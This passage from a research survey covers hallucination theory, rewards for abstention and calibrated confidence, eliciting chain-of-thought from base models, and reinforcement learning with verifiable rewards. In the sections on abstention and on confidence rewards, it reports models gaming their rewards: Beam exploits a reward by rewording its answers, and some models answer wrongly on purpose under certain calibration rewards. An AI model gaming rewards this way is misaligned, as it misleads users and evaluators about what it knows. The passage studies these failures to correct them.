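Here δ is the gap between the total probability the model gives to the accepted statements and their total probability in the training text. Pretraining keeps δ small for the same reason that it tends to calibrate base models.

The proof has two cases. If the model accepts a false statement, it generates that statement with probability above 1/|E|, twice the statement's share of the test. If it rejects true statements, it assigns them very little probability, even though they make up part of the training text. A calibrated model assigns rejected statements about as much total probability as the training text does, so most of that probability must go to rejected statements that are false.

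A model can judge spelling well and rarely makes spelling mistakes, because spelling follows patterns. Birthdays don't, so if a person is missing from the training text, the model can't tell the right date from the 364 wrong ones, and almost any date it gives will be wrong.

To estimate how common such cases are, Kalai and colleagues use a method of Alan Turing's for estimating what a sample has missed. If 20% of the birthday statements in a training set are about people whose birthday appears only once, then about 20% of new statements from the same source would be about people whose birthday hasn't appeared at all. A base model should therefore get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. With s as the share of facts seen once and N as the number of training statements, the full bound for birthdays is

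error rate ≥ s − 2/364 − (35 + 6 ln N) / √N − δ,

and it holds with at least 99% probability. For a billion statements, the two middle terms together subtract about one percentage point. For 10,000 statements they subtract about 91 points, so the bound is useless.

The theorem uses the facts the model saw once only to estimate how many it never saw. It doesn't imply that the model forgets the facts it saw once. Real error rates may be higher, because models also fail to recall many facts they have seen.

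### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

Post-training could teach a model to abstain in these cases. Kalai and colleagues argue that developers discourage this by selecting and tuning models on tests that give no credit for abstaining. Of the ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine scored "I don't know" the same as a wrong answer, and the tenth gave it partial credit.

Suppose a model can reliably answer 60 of 100 questions and has a 10% chance of guessing each of the others correctly. Under plain accuracy, it scores 60 if it abstains on the other 40 and 64 on average if it guesses. Guessing raises the expected score whenever the guess has any chance of being right.

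Kalai and colleagues propose stating a confidence threshold t in each question and penalising errors to match. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t / (1 − t). At a threshold of 75%, the penalty is 3 points (the 2025 preprint misprints it as 2). Answering with a probability p of being right then earns, on average,

p − 3(1 − p) = 4p − 3.

If a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses 3 and abstaining earns 0, the expected score for answering is +0.6 at 90% confidence, 0 at 75% and −1 at 50%. Answering therefore beats abstaining only above 75% confidence. The model that guesses now scores 64 − 3 × 36 = −44, while the one that abstains still scores 60.

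Real models show the same reversal. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a post accompanying the paper, gives results on the factual questions in SimpleQA.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Points per 100 questions at a 75% threshold |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% | −201 |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% | −56 |

The older o4-mini scored higher on accuracy, although it made nearly three times as many errors. Neither model was told about the 75% threshold, and both would have scored better by abstaining on every question.

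*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), the version of the theory published in *Nature*, adds a test with four leading models of the time, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5. Each model answered twice and abstained if it judged the two answers inconsistent. This reduced wrong answers in all four models but also lowered their accuracy, so a developer looking only at accuracy would reject the method.

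### Objections to the theory

Adding more admissions of ignorance to the pretraining text teaches a model how often writers abstain, but the model still has to guess when it answers a question about an unseen fact. The theorem already covers this case, since "I don't know" is a valid response in its setup.

Another objection is that a program would never hallucinate if it stored answers to a fixed list of questions and output "I don't know" for everything else. Kalai and colleagues agree, and conclude that hallucination is inevitable only for base models. Such a program fits the training text badly, so δ is large and the bound does not require any errors. Post-training can likewise reduce errors by giving up calibration to the training text. Search tools also help, but when a search fails, right-or-wrong grading still rewards guessing.

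The theorem also assumes, for simplicity, that facts are random and independent, that each has only one wording, and that the test questions come from the same distribution as the training text. Users may ask about obscure people more or less often than those people appear on the web, so the 20% in the example doesn't predict any chatbot's error rate.

The argument about grading has weaker support than the theorem, because it relies on incentives and a survey of benchmarks. *Abstain-R1* (Liang, Zhai and Kang, 2026) also mentions a rival theory by Guo and Li, that overconfident errors come from pressure to store information in as little space as possible. Both explanations could be true, since limited storage could cause errors that grading then fails to discourage.

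### Giving abstention a middle reward

Reinforcement learning can't reinforce abstention if the model never abstains, and changing the penalty for errors doesn't necessarily help. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues, 2026) uses a rescaled version of the threshold rule, in which a right answer scores 1 − t and a wrong one scores −t. If every sampled response is an answer, raising t lowers all the rewards by the same amount. Training compares each response with others in its group, so the change cancels out.

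The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes how the AI company Reflection dealt with this in Beam, an open-weight model with 501 billion parameters. Beam rarely abstained at first, so the team began with supervised fine-tuning on a set in which about two thirds of the responses were abstentions. The examples came from an earlier version of Beam, because models differ in which questions they can answer. Another model's abstentions could have taught Beam to decline questions it could answer.

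In the reinforcement learning that followed, a right answer received a reward of 1, an abstention 0.5 and a wrong answer 0. Answering therefore has a higher expected reward than abstaining only when the model is more than 50% likely to be right. If 16 attempts at a question produce 4 right answers, 4 abstentions and 8 wrong answers, the mean reward is 0.375. Subtracting this mean from each reward and dividing by the standard deviation gives an advantage of about +1.51 for each right answer, +0.30 for each abstention and −0.90 for each wrong answer, so training makes both right answers and abstentions more likely for this question. If the attempts contain only right answers and abstentions, training makes abstentions less likely.

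An earlier version of the reward had five levels and distinguished confident answers from hedged ones. Beam learned to exploit it by changing how it worded its answers, so the team reduced the reward to three levels and counted hedged answers as abstentions.

Beam made fewer confident errors as training progressed, while its accuracy on questions it could already answer stayed about the same. Reflection concludes that the training changed when Beam answers but taught it no new facts. The training also made Beam less likely to switch from abstaining to guessing when it reasoned for longer. Among questions on which Beam abstained after little reasoning, it gave wrong answers after extended reasoning to 41% before reinforcement learning and 12% afterwards.

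### Training on questions that have no answer

Liang and colleagues trained Abstain-R1 from Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small post-trained model. Some of the training questions had missing information, such as computing x² + y when y isn't defined. On these, "I don't know" earned 0.3 points, and correctly naming what was missing earned another 0.7. On answerable questions, a right answer earned 1 point and "I don't know" lost 1 point.

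| Version | Answerable: right | Answerable: wrong | Answerable: abstained | Unanswerable: abstained |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Starting model | 48.8% | 32.4% | 18.8% | 9.4% |
| Starting model with five examples in the prompt | 50.4% | 26.4% | 23.2% | 59.2% |
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 55.4% | 27.3% | 17.3% | 51.9% |
| Trained without unanswerable questions | 67.5% | 32.0% | 0.5% | 4.4% |
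| No penalty for needless abstention | 46.1% | 17.7% | 36.2% | 82.4% |
| Abstain-R1 | 57.2% | 22.4% | 20.4% | 68.1% |

The version trained without unanswerable questions had the highest accuracy and almost stopped abstaining, even when no answer existed, which supports the argument about grading. Removing the penalty for needless abstention made the model decline over a third of the questions it should have answered.

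How often a model abstains also depends heavily on the kind of question. On SelfAware, a different set of unanswerable questions, the starting model already abstained 82.3% of the time, and Abstain-R1 raised this to 91.4%.

### Rewarding an honest statement of confidence

Instead of choosing one threshold during training, developers can have the model state its confidence and let users decide when to trust it. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, call their version RLCR. The model gives an answer and a confidence q between 0 and 1. With c = 1 for a right answer and c = 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

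R = c − (q − c)².

If an answer has probability p of being right, the average reward is highest when the model's stated confidence q equals p, and that maximum is p². The model therefore does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right and stating that probability as its confidence.

Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, show that some similar rewards encourage a model to answer wrongly on purpose. This can happen when the squared confidence term has too much weight. If it counts double, an answer with a 30% chance of being right, given with 30% confidence, earns 0.3 − 2 × 0.21 = −0.12 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence earns 0. Tan and colleagues also found this behaviour when training on practical datasets.

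They also connect these rewards to the threshold rule. Consider a threshold t drawn at random with density 2(1 − t), so that low thresholds are more common. If a model answers whenever its stated confidence exceeds t, its average score under the rule equals its RLCR reward, so training with RLCR prepares it for all thresholds at once.

Damani and colleagues trained the Qwen2.5-7B base model with RLCR and with ordinary RLVR on questions that require combining several paragraphs, some of them missing. The RLCR model got 62.1% right and the RLVR model 63.0%, and the rest of their answers were wrong. Neither method rewards abstention, so the benefit of RLCR is in the stated confidence. Its calibration error was 0.03 with RLCR, 0.37 with RLVR and 0.53 in the base model. On six other datasets, the errors were 0.21, 0.46 and 0.40 respectively. A user who accepts the RLCR model's answers only when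 its stated confidence is at least 75% will still make some bad decisions on unfamiliar material, but far fewer than with RLVR.

### Letting a separate component decide

Terven and colleagues compared training the answering model, Qwen3-14B, with leaving it unchanged and filtering its answers. The table averages results on TriviaQA at thresholds of 65% and 85%.

| Method | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
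| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Threshold stated in the prompt | 45.3% | 34.1% | 20.6% |
| Best reinforcement learning version | 21.5% | 6.1% | 72.4% |
| Filter using P(True), the model's own judgment of its answer | 15.6% | 4.6% | 79.8% |
| Filter using a trained selector | 26.4% | 4.5% | 69.1% |

The selector is a copy of the model with an adapter, trained on 8,000 of the original model's answers, each labeled right or wrong. It returned many more right answers than the P(True) filter did, with about the same share of wrong ones.

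All four reinforcement learning versions made the model abstain more, but the differences between them varied too much across runs to show which design was best. On a second dataset, NQ-Open, every method scored worse than always abstaining would have. The selector was trained on TriviaQA and did not transfer well enough to NQ-Open.

### A late correction inside the network

Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, looked for the point at which a model decides to answer. They studied ten post-trained models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, using questions that had no known answer or lacked necessary information. Just before each response began, they compared the highest raw score of any token that could open an abstention with the highest score of any other token:

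Δ = (top score for answering) − (top score for abstaining).

A positive Δ means the model leans towards answering. In one example with an unanswerable question, Δ was 3.25, so the most likely opening of an answer was about 26 times as probable as the most likely opening of an abstention. The sign of Δ matched whether the models then answered or abstained in 97.6% of cases.

Δ was usually lower for unanswerable questions, so the models did distinguish them from answerable ones. But Δ still favoured answering for an average of 27% of the unanswerable questions, ranging from 11% to 41% across models.

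Nguyen and colleagues then searched for the parts of each network that control this choice by learning which ones they could switch off. A median of 5.2% of the components mattered. Those that promote answering tend to act in earlier layers, and those that promote abstaining act later, often too weakly to reverse the tendency to answer.

Amplifying the abstention components up to threefold cut answers to unanswerable questions from 29.6% to 19.7% but raised needless abstentions from 32.0% to 41.5%. A small classifier that used the activity of all the identified components chose correctly between answering and abstaining 81.4% of the time, compared with 69.2% for the sign of Δ, and cut needless abstentions to 12.7%. The network contains information about answerability that its output doesn't fully reflect.

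The study didn't include base models, so it can't show whether pretraining or post-training creates these components. Recognising that a question has no answer also differs from recognising that one has forgotten or never learned the answer, as with an obscure person's birthday.

### What is elicited and what is taught

The uncertainty signal is mostly latent in the base model. In Liang and colleagues' experiment, five examples in the prompt, only one of them an abstention, raised abstention on unanswerable questions from 9.4% to 59.2%. That model had already been through post-training, but a few lines of code could do something similar with a base model by sampling 20 short answers and abstaining unless at least 15 agree. Where agreement matches accuracy, this comes close to the 75% rule. Training connects the signal to the words "I don't know" and may also sharpen it. Terven and colleagues'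 selector ranked a right answer above a wrong one 85% of the time, compared with 78% for the original P(True) score.

Developers or users have to set the confidence threshold below which a model says "I don't know", because the model's probabilities don't determine how much worse a wrong answer is than no answer. Kalai and colleagues point out that inventing the meaning of an acronym does less harm than inventing the weight limit of a lift. Abstention therefore combines an ability elicited from the base model with a policy taught in post-training, and that policy can be as simple as a single threshold.

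### How often leading models guess

AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge, measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it fails to give the right one. Live in the Future, a website that compiles such results, lists rates of 86% for GPT-5.5, 50% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 36% for Claude Opus 4.7. These figures are second-hand, and newer ones have since replaced all three models.

The test also has a combined index, which subtracts the percentage of wrong answers from the percentage of right ones. In October 2026, Reflection listed scores for four open-weight models: 22.6 for GLM 5.3, 14.2 for Inkling, 10.8 for Beam and 6.6 for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. The index doesn't show how often each model abstains. A score of 11 could mean 55% right and 44% wrong, or 21% right, 10% wrong and 69% abstentions.

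Right-or-wrong benchmarks alone can't explain the gap between 36% and 86% in how often the models guess, because their developers compete on many of the same benchmarks. Differences in how the developers train their models probably matter a great deal.

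## Chain-of-thought reasoning before any reinforcement learning

A chain of thought is text in which a model works through a problem before stating its answer. The model does a limited amount of computation for each token, and a hard problem may need more than a short, direct answer allows. Writing out the steps helps because it adds computation and lets the model build on its intermediate results.

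Wang and colleagues tested the Olmo-3-7B base model on a problem from MATH-500, a set of 500 competition-style mathematics problems. The task was to find how many students a school has if 834 of them, two-thirds of the school, take music. The model wrote 1,002 when the researchers started its response with "Answer". When they started it with "Okay" instead, the model worked through the problem and reached the correct answer, 1,251.

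Reliable reasoning means writing out steps when a problem needs them, staying on the problem, checking the work and finishing with an answer. Base models can do each of these, but only sometimes.

### What a base model does by default

Wang and colleagues sampled four responses from Olmo-3-7B to each MATH-500 problem. The prompt asked for a step-by-step solution, but only 42% of the responses were correct. The prompt's last sentence had no full stop, so most responses began by adding one. The line break that followed was closely related to whether the answer was correct.

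| Start of the response | Share of responses | Correct |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Full stop, then a blank line | 29% | 71.6% |
| Full stop, then a single new line | 56% | 24.8% |
| Anything else | 15% | 45.6% |

Easier problems don't explain the difference, because on the 340 problems where only some responses had the blank line, those responses were correct 47 percentage points more often than the others.

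After a blank line, 95% of responses continued with "Okay". After a single new line, 29% continued with "Answer", and only 14% of those were right. Another 24% continued with "Problem", and 1% of those were right. In one response that the researchers started with "Problem", the model restated the task and listed the steps for solving it but never did the calculation.

About half of all responses contained a checking phrase such as "let me verify", and about half contained a sign of backtracking such as "wait". About 12% reached the limit of 31,744 tokens before finishing. A single attempt usually failed, but when the model had 16 attempts at each problem, at least one was right for 94% of the problems.

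### How researchers found reasoning in base models

The first methods changed the prompt and not the model's weights. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) used few-shot prompts whose examples included the intermediate reasoning steps. *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* (Kojima, Gu and colleagues, 2022) used the instruction "Let's think step by step". A sceptic could still say that the model gets its method for solving the problem from the examples or the instruction.

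Wang and Zhou (2024), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning without Prompting*, removed that help by giving PaLM-2 Large, a Google base model, only a question followed by "A:". When the model always chose the most likely next token, it tended to answer at once. So they started a separate response with each of the ten most likely first tokens and let the model continue as before.

In one problem, a glass costs $5, every second glass costs 60% of that, and a customer buys 16 glasses. The most likely first token led straight to the wrong answer, $60. The tenth most likely token led to a response that began "We can calculate", worked through the discount and reached the correct answer, $64.

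To pick a response without knowing the right answer, Wang and Zhou measured how decisively the model wrote its final answer:

Δ = average over the answer's tokens of (p₁ − p₂),

where p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities of the two most likely tokens at each position. Δ was 0.029 for the direct answer of $60 and 0.994 for the reasoned answer of $64. In the first 100 questions of GSM8K, the set of school mathematics problems, 88% of the responses with the highest Δ contained a chain of thought.

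Choosing responses this way raised accuracy on GSM8K from 34.8% to 63.2%, close to the instruction-tuned version's 67.8%. Taking the most common answer from ten ordinary samples gave only 40.6%, because nearly all of them started with a direct answer. Wang and Zhou suspect that base models answer directly because most questions in their training text are simple. They found few reasoned responses on complex artificial tasks, where they think the examples in a few-shot prompt do teach the model a method.

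DeepSeek described its R1 model as starting to check its work and change course during reinforcement learning. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) disputed this in *There May Not Be Aha Moment in R1-Zero-like Training*, reporting that base models already did both.

Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, found that some base models check their results and abandon failing approaches far more often than others. They used the game Countdown, in which a player combines given numbers to reach a target. For example, 25, 30, 3 and 4 make 32 as (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. Qwen-2.5-3B did both far more often than Llama-3.2-3B, and even the much larger Llama-3.1-70B seldom backtracked. These behaviours were also uncommon in 200,000 documents from two collections of mathematical text, so a base model may see few examples of them unless developers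 add some.

### Finding an opening without an answer key

Wang and Zhou had to try ten openings for every question. Wang and colleagues looked for one opening that would work on all of them. They first had the base model propose 20 openings of up to two tokens, the ones it was most likely to write itself on 30 training problems. They then sampled 16 responses per problem after each opening and measured how much the final answers agreed, using entropy:

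H = −Σ p(a) log₂ p(a).

Here p(a) is the share of the 16 responses that give answer a. If all 16 agree, H is 0 bits, and if they split evenly between two answers, it is 1 bit. The method selects the opening with the lowest average H. It can do this without knowing the correct answers, because a base model's answers tend to be more accurate when they agree.

For Olmo-3-7B, the search chose a full stop, a blank line and "Okay". The same cue had made the model more selective about refusing requests. Here it lowered the average entropy (H) from 1.46 bits to 0.44. In a wider test of 500 openings, it ranked eighth, with accuracy 1.1 percentage points below the best.

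The table compares the base model, with and without the cue, to the same model after reinforcement learning with no supervised fine-tuning first. AMC and AIME are mathematics competitions, and HumanEval tests programming.

| Test | Base, no cue | Base, two-token cue | After reinforcement learning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MATH-500 | 42.2% | 77.9% | 75.0% |
| GSM8K | 45.1% | 85.9% | 60.5% |
| AMC 2023 | 30.9% | 59.5% | 66.2% |
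| AIME 2024 | 12.0% | 23.3% | 35.2% |
| HumanEval | 50.2% | 69.8% | 68.5% |

With the cue, 98% of the MATH-500 responses contained a checking phrase, up from 50%. The share of problems the model solved at least once in 16 attempts rose only from 94.0% to 95.4%. By that measure, the cue makes success more likely on problems the model could already solve with enough attempts.

A more explicit instruction worked less well. An automated optimiser with access to the correct answers produced the opening "Let's analyze the problem carefully", which gave 67.0%. Four worked examples in the prompt gave only 38.8% without the cue and 67.5% with a version of it. Those examples had short solutions, and the model may have copied their brevity.

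Reinforcement learning makes the model more likely to start with this cue by itself, raising the probability from 14% to 65% in one run. Wang and colleagues got a similar accuracy gain by editing one weight matrix so that the model almost always wrote the cue.

But the cue does not raise scores as much as full post-training does. Olmo-3-7B's Instruct and Think versions scored 92.1% and 96.5% on MATH-500. The effect depends on the model. The cue "Alright," raised Qwen3-14B from 72.2% to 86.6% on MATH-500, about as high as reinforcement learning did, but slightly reduced its programming score. No opening worked for Llama-3.1-8B, which scored at most 2% without worked examples. With four examples it reached 18.7%, and adding a cue lowered that score.

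### Length alone does not explain the gain

The cue also made Olmo's responses longer, from an average of about 4,800 tokens to 6,700, so the extra computation might have caused the improvement. To test this, Wang and colleagues tried ten openings made of random tokens. All of them produced longer responses than no cue, but their accuracy was between 27% and 47%. One averaged 11,540 tokens and scored 33.3%.

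They also regraded the existing responses after cutting each one off at a token limit, and counted a response as correct only if the right answer had appeared by then. Responses with the cue were correct more often at every limit from 1,000 tokens up. Without the cue, majority voting needed nine responses per problem, and 6.7 times as many tokens, to match the accuracy of a single response with the cue.

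The cue has to come early. In one test, accuracy was 38% without "Okay", 69–71% when it was inserted at the start of the first or second paragraph, and 23–30% when it was inserted at the start of the third to sixth. By the third paragraph, the response has probably taken another form, such as a short answer, and a single word doesn't reliably change it.

### Teaching the model to reason after "Chicken"

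Olmo's mid-training data may explain the effect of "Okay". The data include many reasoning traces, which are long worked solutions written by other models, and 83% of them begin with "Okay". To test whether such associations create cues, Wang and colleagues returned to the checkpoint from the end of pretraining and repeated part of mid-training with edited text.

In one edit, they replaced "okay" with "chicken" everywhere. In another, they kept that change and replaced the label "Question:" with "Okay," in a set of short question-and-answer documents. The table gives accuracy on MATH-500 when each word follows a full stop and a blank line.

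| First word | Original data | "Okay" becomes "chicken" | "Question:" also becomes "Okay," |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None supplied | 13.8% | 23.3% | 26.7% |
| Okay | 31.9% | 38.3% | 0.2% |
| Chicken | 2.4% | 37.2% | 40.1% |
| Hmm | 30.4% | 37.5% | 40.2% |

The scores are low partly because these runs used only a tenth of the normal mid-training data. With the full amount, the edit raised accuracy after "Chicken" from 18.2% to 76.9%.

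The responses changed in line with the scores. Asked to factor an algebraic expression, the model trained on the original data continued from "Chicken" with an invented problem about chicken nuggets. The model trained on the first edit continued "Chicken, so I need to factor the expression" and solved it. When completing an ordinary definition, it still described a chicken as a bird. After the second edit, the model continued from "Okay" with a new question and answer instead of solving the problem it was given.

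Wang and colleagues did the same with an instruction in the prompt. They replaced "step by step" with "duck duck goose" throughout the mid-training data, then prompted the model with "Think duck duck goose". Accuracy was 16.5%, up from 6.4% with the original data. "Think step by step" gave 14.9% in the same edited model, so the meaning of the words mattered less than the documents they had appeared in.

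These edits show that training data can determine which words trigger reasoning. Both edits kept the reasoning traces in the data and changed only the words around them, so they leave open where the model learned to reason.

### Power sampling

*Reasoning with Sampling* (Karan and Du, 2025) uses power sampling, which favours responses that are probable as a whole, whereas a cue changes the start of a response. If the base model assigns probability p(x) to a complete response x, power sampling aims to choose x with probability proportional to p(x)^α. With α = 4, a response twice as likely as another under the base model becomes 16 times as likely.

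Lowering the temperature also favours likely text, but it does so one token at a time, without considering where each token leads. Suppose a solution can begin in two ways. Opening A has a probability of 40% and always leads to the same solution. Opening B has a probability of 60% and leads to three different solutions, each with an overall probability of 20%. With α = 2, the two methods weigh the openings as follows:

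- Low temperature: 0.4² = 0.16 for A and 0.6² = 0.36 for B, so it picks A 31% of the time.
- Power sampling: 0.4² = 0.16 for A and 3 × 0.2² = 0.12 for B, so it picks A 57% of the time.

Low temperature favours B because it is the more likely first step, while power sampling favours A because it leads to the single most likely solution. Power sampling could therefore help in mathematics, where a plausible first step may leave only weak ways to continue.

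Calculating these probabilities exactly would require adding up every possible response. Karan and Du use a standard approximation, the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm. It writes a draft, picks a random position, rewrites everything after it, and then decides whether to keep the new version. If the rewrite comes from ordinary sampling and has the same length, the chance of keeping it is

min {1, [p(new) / p(old)]^(α−1)}.

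With α = 4, a rewrite that is more likely than the old version always replaces it, and one that is half as likely replaces it one time in eight. Karan and Du draw their rewrites at a low temperature, which requires a further correction. They build the response in blocks of 192 tokens and attempt ten rewrites after each block. The procedure never checks whether the answer is right.

On MATH-500, power sampling raised the Qwen2.5-Math-7B base model's score from 49.6% to 74.8%, compared with 78.5% after reinforcement learning. On HumanEval, the base model with power sampling scored 57.3%, while the trained model, whose reinforcement learning used only mathematics problems, scored 53.7%. Low temperature alone reached 69.0% on MATH-500, about three-quarters of the gain from power sampling. Part of the improvement therefore comes from avoiding unlikely tokens, which also helped base models follow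 instructions better at low temperature.

Power sampling generates nearly nine times as many tokens as ordinary sampling. A later version, *Power-SMC* (2026), reports similar accuracy at 7 to 40 times the speed. *Sample Where You Struggle* (Guo, Guo and colleagues, 2026) concentrates the rewriting where the model is uncertain and reports speed-ups of up to 12.6 times. On harder competition problems, however, *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) found no consistent gain from power sampling.

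### Fine-tuning on about a thousand solutions

Supervised fine-tuning on a small set of worked solutions needs fewer resources than other common ways to train reasoning into a model's weights. In Raghavendra and colleagues' comparison, the base model trained on 1,000 worked mathematics problems scored about three times as high on GSM8K as the one trained on general chat examples. The best-known example with long reasoning traces is *s1* (Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues, 2025), which used 1,000 questions, but it started from an instruction-tuned model, so it is less direct evidence about base models.

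A thousand solutions cover only a small part of mathematics, so much of what a model learns from them may be how to work through a problem. Gandhi and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning Llama-3.2-3B on Countdown solutions written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which included checking and backtracking. After reinforcement learning, the model matched or exceeded Qwen-2.5-3B, which had reached about 60%, while Llama without these solutions had reached about 30%.

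Fine-tuning on solutions that contained the same behaviours but ended in wrong answers worked just as well. Solutions of the same length filled with placeholder tokens did not help. Showing the model how to search for an answer therefore mattered more than showing it correct answers. Gandhi and colleagues measured these gains after reinforcement learning, so the results don't show how much fine-tuning alone would have achieved.

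### Latent, or already taught in mid-training?

All these methods bring out reasoning that the model can already do before reinforcement learning begins, so a developer can plan post-training to bring out the skill rather than add it. It is harder to tell whether ordinary pretraining produced the skill, because the model may have learned it from reasoning traces during mid-training.

The early results favour pretraining as the source of step-by-step reasoning. Prompting for steps worked in 2022, and Wang and Zhou found reasoning in PaLM-2 in early 2024, before developers had today's long reasoning traces to train on. Models could have learned to work in steps from the many worked solutions in human text. In Olmo, the "Okay" cue already improved accuracy at the end of pretraining. "Hmm" worked about as well as "Okay", though it began only 13 of the 148,607 traces that Wang and colleagues counted,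 so a cue can work even if few traces begin with it.

There is also good evidence that mid-training teaches the model something. The cue's advantage in Olmo grew during that stage, and the model's most likely continuation changed from "Okay, so I'm not sure" at the end of pretraining to "Okay, let's see." after mid-training. In SmolLM3, another open model, raising the share of reasoning traces from 0.55% to 10% of the mid-training tokens increased accuracy with "Okay" from 19.3% to 25.1%. Many of those responses reached a short token limit, so the figures may understate the effect.

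Gandhi and colleagues provide more direct evidence for teaching. They continued pretraining Llama-3.2-3B on 8.3 million tokens of mathematical text, a tiny amount by pretraining standards but far more than a prompt. They had selected the text for checking, backtracking and similar behaviours and rewritten it as worked solutions. After reinforcement learning, the model performed about as well as Qwen. A control version trained on the same amount of mathematical text with little of this behaviour improved much less.

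Most likely, ordinary pretraining teaches models to solve problems in steps, and training on reasoning traces makes long, self-checking solutions much more common and effective. This would also help explain why no cue worked on Llama-3.1-8B, which came out before such traces were widely available. Repeating Olmo's mid-training without the traces and searching again for the best cue would test this more directly.

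Olmo's base model has also had some indirect benefit from reinforcement learning, because the traces in its training data include solutions by reasoning models such as QwQ, which were themselves trained that way. When two tokens bring out careful checking in Olmo, part of that behaviour may have come from another model's reinforcement learning.

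## What reinforcement learning adds to a base model's reasoning

A well-chosen opening makes a base model reason more reliably, but reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) usually gives higher scores on hard problems. Researchers disagree about why. RLVR may only increase how often the model produces solutions it already finds occasionally, or it may also lead to solutions the base model would practically never have found. There is good evidence for both, and the outcome depends mostly on what the model can do when training starts.

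### One training update

In each update, the model writes a group of attempts, often 8 or 16, at every problem in a batch. A program gives each attempt a reward of 1 if its final answer is right and 0 if not. An attempt's advantage is its reward minus the group's mean reward, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

Training then raises the probability of the tokens in attempts that scored above the group average and lowers it for tokens in the others. Correct attempts get a larger advantage when they are rare. If 1 of 8 attempts is correct, it gets an advantage of +2.65 and each wrong attempt gets −0.38. If 7 of 8 are correct, each correct attempt gets +0.38 and the wrong one gets −2.65.

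Common methods also limit how far one update can move the model. Let r be a token's probability under the new weights divided by its probability when the model wrote the attempt. Training maximises the average over tokens of

min { r · A, clip(r, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A },

where clip keeps r between the two limits. With ε = 0.2, making a token from a successful attempt more than 20% likelier brings no further benefit in that update. The model then writes new attempts with its new weights, and the cycle repeats.

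Because the program checks only the final answer, all the tokens in an attempt share one advantage. If a successful attempt contains a pointless detour, training makes the detour more likely too. Useful steps become more likely relative to useless ones only over many attempts, because they appear more often in successful attempts.

When every attempt in a group fails, all the advantages are 0 and the model learns nothing from the problem. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) avoided this in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* by giving wrong attempts a reward of −1 and not subtracting the mean. Training on an all-wrong group then lowers the probability of those attempts and raises the total probability of all others, but the model still gets no example of a right answer.

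### Base models catch up with enough attempts

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, made the best-known case that RLVR adds no new reasoning. On six mathematics tests, they compared Qwen2.5 and Llama-3.1 base models with versions trained with RLVR directly after pretraining. Both got the same prompts, without worked examples. The trained models did better on a single attempt, but with tens or hundreds of attempts per problem, the base models caught up and then overtook them on all six tests. On one test, Minerva, the 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more of the problems within 128 attempts than its RLVR-trained version.

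For example, suppose the base model solves one problem on 30% of attempts and a second on 2%, and RLVR changes these rates to 90% and 0%. Average accuracy rises from 16% to 45%. But within 256 attempts, the base model almost certainly solves both problems, while the trained model solves only the first.

Yue and colleagues also found that the base models gave reasonable probability to the trained models' solutions. They conclude that RLVR makes a model more efficient at finding right answers, but only to problems the base model can already solve. Fine-tuning on a stronger model's solutions did extend the range of problems a model could solve.

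In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, Du, Tang and colleagues (2026) collected 29 school mathematics problems from GSM8K that Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B got wrong when it always chose its most likely token, but got right after reinforcement learning. With random sampling, the base model already solved these problems on 23.5% of attempts. It solved 60% of them within 4 attempts, 91% within 16, and all 29 within 64.

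None of the 29 problems therefore needed a solution that the base model could not already produce. But they were fairly easy. A success rate of 23.5% gives RLVR plenty of right answers to reinforce, so this result is weak evidence about problems that a base model almost never solves.

### How much of the gain is format

Part of the improvement in early training comes from learning the answer format, which has little to do with reasoning. Du, Tang and colleagues also gave Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, an instruction-tuned model, a short run of reinforcement learning. Its accuracy rose from 5.0% to 17.5% when correct answers also had to be in the requested format, but changed much less when grading ignored the format. This suggests that the model had mainly learned to format its answers as requested.

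The team produced the same effect without training. They identified directions in the hidden states that reinforcement learning had strengthened, most of them related to layout, and added these to the starting model's hidden states. Strict accuracy rose to 19.2%.

Another 2,000 training steps raised lenient accuracy from 30.0% to 40.8%. Strict accuracy also reached 40.8%, so by then the model was no longer losing points for formatting. The rise of about 11 points in lenient accuracy shows that the model got better at finding right answers, though the starting model might have found some of those answers with more attempts.

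*RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) also examines models' internal representations. It concludes that RLVR improves results by changing the output probabilities and leaves the representations of arithmetic errors largely unchanged.

RLVR can work even with a single problem. In *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (2025), Wang, Yang and colleagues trained copies of the Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B base model on one problem each. Training on one of these problems raised the MATH-500 score from 36.0% to 73.6%, the same score as after training on a set of 1,209 problems that included it. Almost every problem they tried raised the score by about 30 points or more.

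The model can't have learned much mathematics from one of the single problems used for training, which is about the pressure of wind on a sail. Before training, the model usually got every step right except the last, a cube root. In 57.8% of samples it answered 12.7, which is correct to one decimal place. The answer key wrongly gives 12.8, so training rewarded a slightly worse answer. Wang, Yang and colleagues attribute some of the gains from training on single problems to better formatting. Encouraging more varied output, with no reward for right answers, raised the MATH-500 score by 27.4 points.

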